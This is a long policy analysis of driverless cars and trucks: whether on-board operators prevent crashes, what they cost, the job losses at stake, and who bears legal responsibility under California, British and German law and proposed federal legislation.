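An on-board operator can prevent a crash only by noticing the danger while the vehicle is moving. Psychologists have long known that people are poor at this kind of watching. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 percent in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

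Reliable automation makes human monitors more likely to miss failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave participants a flight simulation in which they did two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants caught only 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but 82 percent when it varied. They did much better when monitoring the system was their only task, which is a good argument for banning operators from using phones. But the sessions were short and failures were common, whereas an operator in a modern robotaxi might go months without seeing a serious failure.

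A human supervisor may fail to prevent a crash even while watching the road. Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), had 76 people supervise a car with highly reliable automation on a test track for about half an hour. The car then approached a stationary object that the automation did not avoid. Twenty-one people hit the object even though they were looking at it, apparently because they trusted the car to avoid it.

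Drivers also need time to take control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume driving when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds, and typically about 4.5 seconds when they had no other task. A truck at 65 mph travels about 430 feet in 4.5 seconds. These drivers were asked to take over, but an operator gets no such request when the software has missed the danger. People usually react faster in an emergency, though not always well.

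Waymo abandoned a system that relied on this kind of supervision after testing it in 2013. John Krafcik, who then ran the company, told reporters in 2017 that employees in the tests had napped, put on makeup and played with their phones while the car drove on the freeway. The company therefore decided to build a car that did not need human supervision.

The Tempe crash shows how a human operator could have intervened and why one may fail to. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with one operator was traveling at about 44 mph toward Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and it did not identify a collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to reduce false alarms.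 The operator had been looking down at a television show streaming on a phone, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB concluded in 2019 that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That supports the Teamsters' case, since the human had a chance to correct the software's mistake. But the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep operators from becoming complacent. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had cameras pointed at its operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

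Training and supervision can make human operators more likely to prevent a collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, nearly all with trained operators on board. Whenever an operator took over, the company simulated what the car would have done otherwise. The simulations predicted 29 collisions or minor contacts that the operators had prevented, about one every 210,000 miles, and none that would have caused severe injuries.

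This is the best evidence that an on-board operator can prevent collisions, and it comes from a company that wants to run its vehicles without one. However, the operators were supervising older software. As the software improves, operators have fewer errors to catch and find it harder to stay alert.

The premise is therefore only partly true for both trucks and robotaxis. An operator has almost no time to react when a truck swerves at 65 mph, but an attentive operator may have ten seconds or more when the truck is approaching a closed lane. Many of the known errors in cities happen slowly. The Waymo on East Oltorf Street had already stopped for the school bus when it sent a remote assistant a query about the signals, and someone in the driver's seat would probably have seen the flashing lights and kept the car stopped. An operator law based on this research would require short shifts and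 attention monitoring, neither of which AB 33 required.

### Helping after a stop

Once a vehicle has stalled, an operator who has not been paying attention for the past hour can still drive it around the corner.

The Teamsters' argument is most convincing for robotaxis when something goes wrong on the road. With an operator in every car, the San Francisco blackout would not have caused a queue for remote help, and a firefighter on Grant Avenue could have told the operator to move. An operator can also hear a shouted instruction, look under the car after a collision and comfort a frightened passenger. Remote staff can do some of this, but less well. A technician who arrives five minutes later can do nearly all of it, so in a dense city a fleet company could probably provide most of the benefit with far fewer people.

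(The operator would need something to drive with. Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals, so an operator rule like the one in the Massachusetts bill would force both companies to redesign them.)

Heavy trucks spend much of their time far from any technician. Aurora's remote staff cannot steer its trucks, so a truck that stops in a bad place on a rural interstate stays there until someone comes. A trucker on board might be able to move it, check a shifting load or put out a small fire.

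A trucker can also warn other drivers. Federal rules give truckers ten minutes to put out three warning devices, two of them about 100 feet from the truck, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). A five-year exemption that took effect on October 7, 2026, lets driverless trucks flash beacons on the cab instead. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their trucks, objected that the beacons might fail or be hard to see if the truck was on its side. The federal trucking regulator replied that warning triangles also fall over, and that a driver may misplace them or be too badly hurt to set them out.

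The regulator had no data showing that beacons fail more often than triangles, but so few driverless trucks have broken down that this finding is weaker than it sounds. Still, setting out triangles means walking along a freeway in traffic, and Aurora can reasonably say that a beacon puts nobody in danger.

### What an operator would cost

If an on-board operator costs $25 an hour and a robotaxi averages 15 mph, staffing a million miles of driving would take about 67,000 hours and cost about $1.7 million. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes over that distance, so even if operators prevented every one, they would cost roughly $2.5 million per crash prevented. Very few of those crashes cause serious injuries.

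The calculation leaves out blocked ambulances and fire trucks, which might matter more. It also leaves out the possibility that an operator rule could increase injuries. A robotaxi with a paid operator costs about as much to run as a taxi, so companies would deploy fewer of them and people would make more trips with human drivers, who would cause more injuries if Waymo's safety record holds. Aguiar-Curry has insisted that her truck bills were not a ban, because companies could still test and deploy the technology with a human on board. That is legally correct, but a robotaxi company's business depends on not paying a driver.

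At $40 an hour, an operator would cost about 73 cents a mile in a truck going 55 mph, compared with $1.67 in the robotaxi, because the truck goes faster. But federal rules generally limit a trucker to 11 hours of driving before a long rest. If the operator also had to stop, the truck could not run around the clock. Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, identified that ability as an advantage in ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* (2026).

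That is a lot to give up if the software drives as well as a trucker, but reasonable if it does not. Nobody knows yet which is true, so it makes sense to keep an operator in heavy trucks for longer than in robotaxis, but less sense to do so permanently. Under AB 33, the DMV would have had to report on whether to keep the requirement, either by 2031 or after five years of testing, whichever came later. Even after a favorable report, companies would have needed a new law before they could remove the operator.

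### The jobs argument

Many union members would object to driverless trucks even if the trucks never crashed. Driving is a common way to earn a decent living without a college degree. Heavy-truck drivers earned a median of about $57,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Chiolan, using the bureau's counts, listed 2.2 million truckers, 1.5 million people who deliver small packages, 460,000 who deliver food and 440,000 who drive taxis or limousines. That adds up to 4.6 million, or nearly 3 percent of American workers.

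These figures count people who drive for a living now, and far fewer may lose their jobs soon. The usual plan for driverless trucks is to run them between depots beside freeways and leave local streets to human drivers. The sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated in *Driverless?* (2018) that this plan would put about 294,000 long-distance jobs at risk.

Advocates tend to quote much larger figures. In the California lawsuit, the Teamsters warn of around 400,000 lost jobs (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). In New York, Harckham promised job security for more than 270,000 people (Harckham, 2024, *Harckham, Teamsters Announces New Bill Calling for Drivers on Trucks*). That figure covered all jobs in the state's trucking industry, and the same announcement put the number of heavy-truck drivers at 58,300.

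Ride-hailing drivers' earnings may fall long before their jobs disappear. According to Gizmodo's *Uber, Fearing Getting Uber-ed, Finally Sides With Driver Unions*, Uber acknowledged in its policy paper that it saw signs of lower hourly earnings in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where robotaxis are common. Its drivers there also seemed to be spending less of their time carrying passengers. Uber has the data to know, but the finding also helps its campaign for hybrid networks. Only an independent study could separate the effect of robotaxis from changes in demand or in the number of drivers.

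The jobs argument is about who bears the losses from driverless vehicles. Passengers and shareholders gain, while the losses fall on people who chose their work, and sometimes borrowed money for a vehicle, before anyone consulted them about the change. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, spoke of his commitment to taxi drivers when explaining why he had let Waymo's testing permit expire. It seems fair to ask the companies to bear some of the loss.

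Requiring an on-board operator is an expensive way to help drivers who lose work to robotaxis. The operator keeps a wage but spends hours watching a machine, which people do badly and few enjoy. Atlanta's rideshare drivers have proposed a fee of 50 cents to $1 per robotaxi ride, which would go into a fund to help displaced drivers find other work. For a car that gives 20 rides a day, the fee would come to $10 to $20, while an operator for 16 hours would cost $400. The fee would replace only a small part of the lost wages, but the service could continue, and the money could go to the people who had lost work.

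The updated version of a bill before the Washington, D.C., council, released in November 2026, would allow driverless passenger service, cap automated vehicles at 800 and give rideshare drivers the right to organize, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026).

Drivers also help people in ways that no fee would replace. Arthur Gufling, who drives disabled passengers in Boston, told Massachusetts lawmakers that he is trained in CPR and first aid. Jack Maier, a UPS driver, described finding an unconscious man on his route and calling 911. The Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* reports both accounts.

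Other passengers have had worse experiences with drivers. Rachel Tanenhaus, who coordinates disability access for the city of Cambridge, said in Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026) that rideshare drivers sometimes discriminate against disabled people, and that driverless cars could be a key to independence. The Rev. Thomas Bowen of Washington has described taxis passing him by because he is Black, according to EURweb's *Black Baptist Pastors Take on Waymo* (2026). A paid attendant would be worth having on some trips, which is a reason to offer one to passengers who need help, but not to require one in every car.

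### Whether safety is a pretext

Norman accuses the Teamsters of "featherbedding", an old railroad term for rules that make companies employ more workers than they need. Mark Dalton makes a similar charge in the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), where he writes that the union uses talk of safety to "conceal a labor protection argument". He concedes that the union may be right about the missing economic study, but points out that the lawsuit asks the court to throw out the truck rules instead of ordering the study.

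The Teamsters do not conceal their concern about jobs. They talk about it constantly, often in the same sentence as safety, and AB 33 listed both among its reasons. Dalton also reminds the union that its founders, who drove horses, retrained for motor vehicles instead of fighting them, but those vehicles still needed drivers.

The critics have some evidence that jobs shaped the bills. A pure safety rule would specify the crash record at which a human operator is no longer required, but AB 33 gave only a date for a review. It also would have let a driverless big rig run between warehouses while requiring a human in a small delivery van. That distinction matches the work of the union's UPS members better than it matches the danger of a heavy vehicle. But safety could also explain it, since delivery vans use residential streets, where children play and traffic is harder to predict.

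The companies have at least as much money at stake. Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, more than double what it spent a year earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). A former Uber executive told the Financial Times, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose."

A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The Teamsters would gain if people believed that robotaxis block fire trucks, but San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo about one such blockage while it was happening. Waymo gains when people believe that its cars injure fewer people, but outsiders can check that claim against its public crash list. Motive matters more when outsiders cannot check. They have good reason to be equally wary of the union's largest job-loss figures and of Waymo's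 assurances about remote help while the company refuses to say how often its cars need it.

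## Who answers in law when no one is driving

A driver on board would give police and courts someone to hold responsible. Without a driver, several companies and people share the responsibility, and each can blame another.

Suppose a driverless car with a passenger in the back can't make out a traffic signal because of low sun. The car sends a request to a remote assistant, who wrongly answers that the light is green, and the car drives through a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. One company runs the service, a second developed the automated driving system (ADS) and a third built the car. (Tesla and Zoox each do all three.)

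The police may pursue the traffic offense, the cyclist will want compensation, a prosecutor may consider charges, and a regulator may ask whether the service should continue. These are separate kinds of responsibility, and they can fall on different people. The table shows who is likely to be responsible in California, where the rules put most duties on the company that holds the DMV permit.

| Who | Traffic offense | Compensation | Crime | Regulator |
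|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet company | Gets a notice if it holds the permit | Likeliest to pay | Possible but hard to prove | Must answer |
| ADS developer | Gets the notice if it holds the permit | Pays if its software was defective | Possible but hard to prove | Must answer for software defects |
| Vehicle maker | Nothing | Pays only if the car itself was defective | Very unlikely | Must answer for vehicle defects |
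| Remote assistant | Nothing | Liable in theory, but the employer normally pays | Only for extreme carelessness | The company answers |
| Passenger | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### California's notice of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", according to a police post quoted in AP's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*. In California, a ticket for a moving violation counts against an individual's license, so officers could give one only to a licensed person, a DMV spokesperson explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

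Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* pointed out that the registered owner pays parking tickets, so San Francisco could fine Waymo for illegal parking even though nobody could fine it for running a red light. The city gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to Herger's *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (2026). The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each.

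Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" in place of a moving-violation ticket. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, created the notice under *Vehicle Code section 38752*. It lists the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the license plate number.

After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). If the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review, the company has 24 hours.

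After a stop, the DMV learns of the violation from the company responsible for it. A company that fails to forward a notice can lose its permit, but only if the DMV finds out that the notice existed. The forwarding deadline also runs from "receipt", and the rule doesn't define when a company has received a notice left in an empty car. When officers issue a notice without stopping the car, they must send a copy to the DMV. Requiring the same after every stop would be simple, and the omission seems strange after the Cruise case.

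Under the law, the notice carries no fine and creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe. The company can dispute the officer's account. The DMV reviews the incident and may demand video and sensor data. If the company can't correct the fault or keeps repeating it, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit.

In the case of the injured cyclist, the police might not be able to issue a notice. The statute lets an officer issue one "upon observing" a violation, and only the cyclist may have seen the light. California lets a trained officer cite a human driver after investigating a crash the officer didn't witness, so on this point the law is more lenient for robotaxis than for human drivers.

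The Teamsters, in a statement quoted in Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, object to "unequal enforcement" because a human driver gets a ticket while a company gets a notice. Safety engineer Philip Koopman argued in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but a record of violations gives the DMV grounds to act on a pattern.

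Koopman is probably right about what changes a company's behavior. Waymo paid the tickets it received for passing school buses in Austin, but the violations continued for months. However, the state could both collect a fine and keep a record, so his argument doesn't really answer the union's complaint about fairness. The record also has a limited audience. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) promised "visibility and accountability", but neither the statute nor the rule on notices requires the agency to publish the notices.

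### Who counts as the driver

Other states have tried to solve the problem by declaring who the driver is. Florida's traffic law treats the ADS as the vehicle's operator, the legal term for the person driving. This makes it clear that an empty car can legally be on the road, but software can't pay a fine or appear in court, so police still need another rule that identifies the company to pursue.

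Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) as the vehicle's operator, so police have a company to ticket. But this rule applies only to judging compliance with traffic law. It doesn't determine who must compensate an injured cyclist.

In Georgia, the operator is anyone who drives a vehicle or "causes" a fully autonomous one to move with its automated driving system engaged. California has a similar definition for cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Read literally, this wording might cover a passenger who taps a button to start the ride. A prosecutor would probably not try this, and California sends its notices to the permit holder. The wording makes more sense for an owner who sends an automated car on an errand.

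Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Popular Science that automated vehicles should be treated "like any other licensed driver", since someone owns and operates them. When asked how this works in practice, he said he didn't know.

### What the company owes the regulator

California has the clearest rules on a company's responsibility to its regulator. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules it adopted in April 2026, would require the company to give the DMV the full text of the report it sends to NHTSA after the cyclist's crash. This gets around the federal ban on showing states the redacted parts. The duty would continue even if NHTSA abolished its reporting order.

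The DMV can also demand camera footage, sensor data and the car's steering and braking commands. Companies must record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years, a year longer than California normally gives an injured person to sue. They don't have to record what happens after the collision, so a recorder that met only the minimum might have missed Cruise's car dragging the pedestrian.

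The DMV normally gives a company 30 days' notice before suspending or restricting its permit. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately, as it did with the freeway ban in November. If the company then requests a hearing, the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. CBS News reported that the incidents behind the November ban happened despite an earlier restriction.

The rules would have allowed the DMV to go much further than a freeway ban. It can immediately suspend any vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system, and Waymo's November recall appears to have covered its whole fleet. The DMV's decision shows that a regulator with the power to impose severe penalties doesn't have to use it.

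None of this compensates the cyclist. Companies must prove to the DMV that they have insurance, a bond or enough of their own funds to pay court judgments, but the cyclist first has to win a judgment or persuade the company to settle.

### Why the cyclist might struggle to win

The usual claim after a road crash is negligence. The injured person must show that a driver owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and caused the injury as a result. Running a red light usually settles whether the driver was careless, because California law presumes that someone who breaks a safety law was careless. The cyclist needs a witness or dashcam footage, and perhaps a police report.

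A company can argue that the red-light law doesn't apply because it is addressed to a "driver", which California defines as a person, and no person was driving. The Assembly Committee on Transportation took the view that remote assistants perform no part of the driving task. The cyclist may then have to prove that the company was careless in designing, testing or supervising the system, which is much harder than proving that the car ran a red light.

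The assistant's mistake gives the cyclist a simpler case than if the software had misread the light by itself. An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, and courts are used to dealing with carelessness like giving a wrong answer about a traffic light. If the assistant works for a contractor abroad, the companies may argue about which of them is the employer. But only the fleet company's logs record whether the error was the assistant's or the software's.

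The alternative is a product liability claim, in which the cyclist argues that the car or its software had a defect and doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The defect can be in how the company made a particular car, in the design, or in missing warnings. In a red-light case, the claim would nearly always be about design. In most states, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. In California, once the cyclist shows that the design caused the injury, the company may instead have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

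Even so, somebody has to work out what the software did. The cyclist's experts would need the sensor recordings, the software version and probably the company's test results, though its lawyers will want to keep those results confidential. Machine learning makes the work harder. The system learned to recognize traffic lights from a huge number of examples, so there may be no faulty line of code that explains why it misread this one.

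Suppose the broken leg justifies $80,000 in compensation and the experts cost $150,000. No sensible lawyer would take that case to trial, however strong it was. The company knows this, which affects what it will offer to settle.

Victims can win such cases when the injury is severe enough. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the plaintiffs needed an outside expert to recover data that Tesla had said it did not have. Someone with a less serious injury, such as a broken leg, can't pursue a case that takes this much time and expertise.

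### A human driver's duty for a computer

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman argue that the law should hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer pay when the computer driver breaches that duty. This would avoid the need to search for a defect.

A court would then ask whether a careful human driver would have done what the car did. If a careful person would have stopped for the light, the computer driver was negligent, and the cyclist wouldn't need to know why it failed. The evidence would be much the same as in any other crash. The company could defend itself by showing that the light was green or that the cyclist swerved into the car's path.

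A lawsuit has already relied on this idea. In 2018, Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, sued General Motors after a collision with one of Cruise's test cars in San Francisco, alleging that the car had driven negligently. The company settled, so no court decided whether a car can be negligent. Settlements like this are one reason to write the rule into a statute, since the question may otherwise stay open for years.

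One objection is that a driverless car makes different mistakes from a person. It doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, but it may make an error that no sober adult would, such as driving into wet concrete. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that a court should look at the system's driving as a whole, since the same software drives every car. In his view, a manufacturer would meet its duty if it had shown in testing that its vehicles were at least twice as safe as ordinary ones and had warned people of the remaining risk.

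Under Geistfeld's test, Waymo might owe the cyclist nothing for running the light, because its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. That result is hard to accept, since nobody excuses a surgeon's careless mistake just because the surgeon's other patients did unusually well.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin make nearly the opposite objection in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). They would eventually make manufacturers pay for injuries arising from the operation of their automated vehicles, whether or not anyone was at fault. This would help a cyclist hurt by a car that behaved as well as any human could have. It would also make Waymo pay when a speeding motorist hits one of its stationary cars, which seems unfair while most vehicles on the road still have human drivers.

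More liability seems unlikely to hold back a fleet with a good safety record, though the companies' main worry is that it would slow down a technology that prevents injuries. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If it paid $100,000 for each one, regardless of fault, the cost would be 6.7 cents a mile, about a twenty-fifth of the estimated cost of putting an operator in the car. A few enormous jury awards could raise that figure. A company with a poor record would pay much more, and liability is meant to have that effect.

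A weakness of the proposed human standard is that a company might escape liability when its car's lasers detect a cyclist in the dark but the car fails to brake, because a careful person could not have seen the cyclist. The cyclist could still bring a product liability claim, but that would again require expensive experts. A court could avoid this problem by asking what a careful driver would have done with the information the car had.

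### When it becomes a crime

Criminal responsibility is the hardest kind to assign when a car drives itself, because reckless driving requires a human driver. A remote assistant who has five seconds to decide and makes an honest mistake has usually committed no crime in the United States, where prosecutors generally must prove something much worse than ordinary carelessness.

Prosecutors can charge a company with a crime. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its neglected equipment started a wildfire in California. A fleet company that knew its cars ran red lights, and kept them on the road until one killed somebody, might face the same charge. A single crash that broke a cyclist's leg almost certainly would not lead to a charge against the company.

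The two best-known American prosecutions involving automated cars followed this pattern. Prosecutors criminally charged Cruise over its false report to NHTSA but not over the injury. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and its safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the safety driver's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the company that designed the system.

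### Britain's authorized self-driving entity

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, before driverless cars arrived in Britain. The Act allows the government to authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, will often be the ADS developer or the vehicle maker. It must show that it is of good repute, has enough money and is competent to do the job.

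If an authorized car runs a red light while driving itself, it commits a "traffic infraction" under British law. The regulator can order the company responsible to fix the problem or compensate people, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorization. California's notice is similar but carries no fine. The British government must also set safety principles meant to ensure that the cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is close to the standard Widen and Koopman want, although the British principles guide the approval of vehicles and don't decide an individual's claim.

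Some automated cars will have a person on board who can take over, called the user-in-charge. That person generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. For journeys without a user-in-charge, including any robotaxi ride, the Act provides for a second responsible company, the licensed operator, which oversees the journey and deals with breakdowns and other problems. The same company can hold both roles.

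In the imagined crash, the self-driving entity answers for the car's driving, but the licensed operator employs the assistant who gave the wrong answer, so it is unclear which of them is responsible. If they are different companies, each will have a reason to blame the other. The regulator can at least investigate both, and neither can claim that it had no duty.

The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give the regulator false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it requires. The offense becomes more serious if someone later dies or is seriously injured in a related incident. Each company must nominate a person to be responsible for the information, and courts can punish that person as well as the company. The risk of prison would probably have led a nominated executive at Cruise to read the company's crash report more carefully than its lawyers did.

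Statutory incident inspectors will investigate what went wrong without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. They will have powers to enter premises and collect evidence themselves.

The compensation rule comes from an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The injured person doesn't have to find out whether the software, the car or the assistant was to blame. An insurer has the money and experts to argue with a software company, and it can spread the cost over many similar claims.

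Most of this was not yet in force in December 2026. The government said in June 2025 that it would bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, and the authorization and operator licensing schemes do not appear to have started early. The government planned to allow small pilot services from spring 2026 under a separate permit system. The insurer's duty has been law since April 2021, but it applied only to vehicles on an official list, which was still empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. Britain therefore has almost no experience of using these rules, although they are a very good plan for dealing with the cyclist's crash.

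### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles since July 2021. It requires every such vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person, not a company. The supervisor can work remotely and doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time.

The supervisor has two main powers. The first is to approve or reject a maneuver that the vehicle proposes when it can't continue by itself, such as crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down truck. The second is to shut the driving system down, which the supervisor must do when the vehicle signals the need. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor has to contact the passengers and take steps to keep traffic safe.

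Even with approval, the vehicle must not perform a maneuver that would endanger someone and must instead seek a minimal risk condition. This safeguard is sensible but has the same weakness as the one in Austin, because a car that can't read a signal may not detect that an approved maneuver is dangerous.

The law also gives duties to the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it at its own expense. For a robotaxi, this is normally the fleet company. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the risks and show that the system is secure against hacking. German authorities approve the vehicle and the area where it will operate.

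Under German traffic law, the keeper must generally compensate an injured person without proof of fault, unless something like a natural disaster caused the crash. When an automated vehicle is driving itself, the limit on compensation for deaths and injuries is €10 million per accident, double the usual amount. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor, and an injured cyclist could claim from the keeper's insurer without knowing who the supervisor was.

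Criminal law is harsher. Germany can punish ordinary carelessness that injures someone, so a supervisor who hastily approved a move through a red light might face prosecution. The company could not be prosecuted, because German criminal law applies only to people, although the authorities can fine a business. This comes close to writing Elish's crumple zone into law, because a supervisor who handles too many vehicles may make a mistake as a result of the company's staffing, and the law sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

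### What naming someone in advance achieves

Laws that assign responsibility before a crash help an injured cyclist most. British and German law both give the injured person an insurer to claim from, and the companies can dispute liability among themselves afterwards. California also names a responsible company, but only for dealing with police and the DMV. A cyclist injured there still has to show who was careless or what was defective.

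Deciding in advance who must pay also changes how companies behave before anything goes wrong. A fleet company that knows it will have to pay for a developer's mistakes has more reason to demand test results, or a promise of repayment, when it signs the contract than one that expects to argue about fault later. British law probably assigns responsibility best for safety information, because it makes a named individual answerable for what the company tells the regulator.

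Germany's supervisor differs in having the legal authority to stop the vehicle. That could matter a lot when a car behaves strangely and everyone else is waiting for permission to act. But the supervisor, like a remote assistant, relies mainly on the vehicle to signal that something is wrong. In the red-light case, the supervisor would be using the same camera and would see the same glare.

A named party will sometimes pay for another's mistake, and the companies might reasonably complain about that. But they are much better placed than the cyclist to correct it, because they have contracts with one another and access to the recordings, and they can afford to wait. An American state could adopt the insurer-pays-first rule without creating a self-driving entity or a technical supervisor, and the rule would cost a company with Waymo's injury record very little.

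## Whether federal, state or local government should decide

Preemption means that federal law displaces state or local law. A state can decide which insurer pays an injured cyclist first, for example, but it can't set its own stopping distance for robotaxis because a federal brake standard already covers that. Much of the fight in Congress over driverless vehicles is about how much further preemption should extend.

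### Three kinds of preemption

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not do something. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 has such a clause, which keeps states from setting their own stopping distances. But the clause applies only where a federal standard exists, and none yet covers how well an automated driving system drives, so California can require companies to test their cars before they carry passengers.

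Courts can infer field preemption without an express preemption clause. They do so when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it seems to have left the states no room to regulate, as many courts have held for air safety. Current federal law on driverless vehicles is far less thorough than that. If Congress told NHTSA to license every ADS, decide where it could drive and supervise its remote staff, a court might conclude that federal law preempted California's permits.

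Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied on the second ground to block a lawsuit claiming that a 1987 Honda should have had a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints, and a verdict for the driver would have removed that choice.

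Zoox could make a similar argument if a state required steering wheels. It could obey both governments by adding a wheel, but to exempt the robotaxi, NHTSA had to find that doing so was in the public interest, and the state's rule would defeat the exemption. Tesla would have a weaker case, because it certified the Cybercab itself and NHTSA has made no such finding.

### Where design ends and operation begins

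The federal government has traditionally regulated the vehicle, and the states have regulated the driver. This division worked well when the driver was separate from the car.

A rule requiring a steering wheel is clearly about design. For a Cybercab, a rule requiring a human on board is about design as well as operation. States have always decided who may drive, but the human would also need controls to drive with. Licensing remote workers also seems to be a matter for the states, but this is less clear when a worker in one office helps cars in several states. SB 1246 avoids the worst of this problem by accepting any license valid for driving in California.

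The federal government has also moved into regulating operation. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a new way of handling exemptions for automated vehicles. The company gets an "operational authorization" tailored to what its system can do now, which might begin with a few slow vehicles in one area. NHTSA can then loosen or tighten the terms without restarting the process, much as California's DMV does with its permits.

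For years, a federal rule on warning triangles effectively required trucks nationwide to have a human on board, because somebody had to put the triangles on the road. Aurora and Waymo's former trucking division asked for a waiver in 2023, according to Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026). The Biden administration refused, and the companies sued. In October 2025 the Trump administration settled by giving only Aurora a waiver, which had to be renewed every three months. A broader five-year exemption came a year later, and a future administration might not renew it.

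### The SELF DRIVE Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 7390, would require a company to write a safety case before it could sell or deploy an automated driving system. Its sponsor is Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican. Congress failed to pass earlier versions in 2017 and 2021.

The safety case would have to support the company's conclusion that its system "will not present an unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury. It would describe the hardware, the operational design domain and the company's analysis of hazards. It would also explain how the system responds to a crash, detects school buses and emergency workers, and obeys traffic law. Cruise would rightly have had to explain why its car pulled over after a collision. But NHTSA would see the safety case only if it asked for it, and the bill does not require government approval or an outside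 assessor.

The company would need a safety case for each version of its software. That might have helped in Austin, where a new release made Waymo's cars worse at stopping for school buses. The January draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* suggested, but did not require, that companies also describe how they check software changes before release and how they investigate near misses. The February bill leaves this out.

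Enforcement could be difficult. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, but the law firm Sidley Austin notes in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* that the bill relies on words like "appropriately" and "likely". If NHTSA rejected a safety case, the company could argue that the agency was enforcing an opinion.

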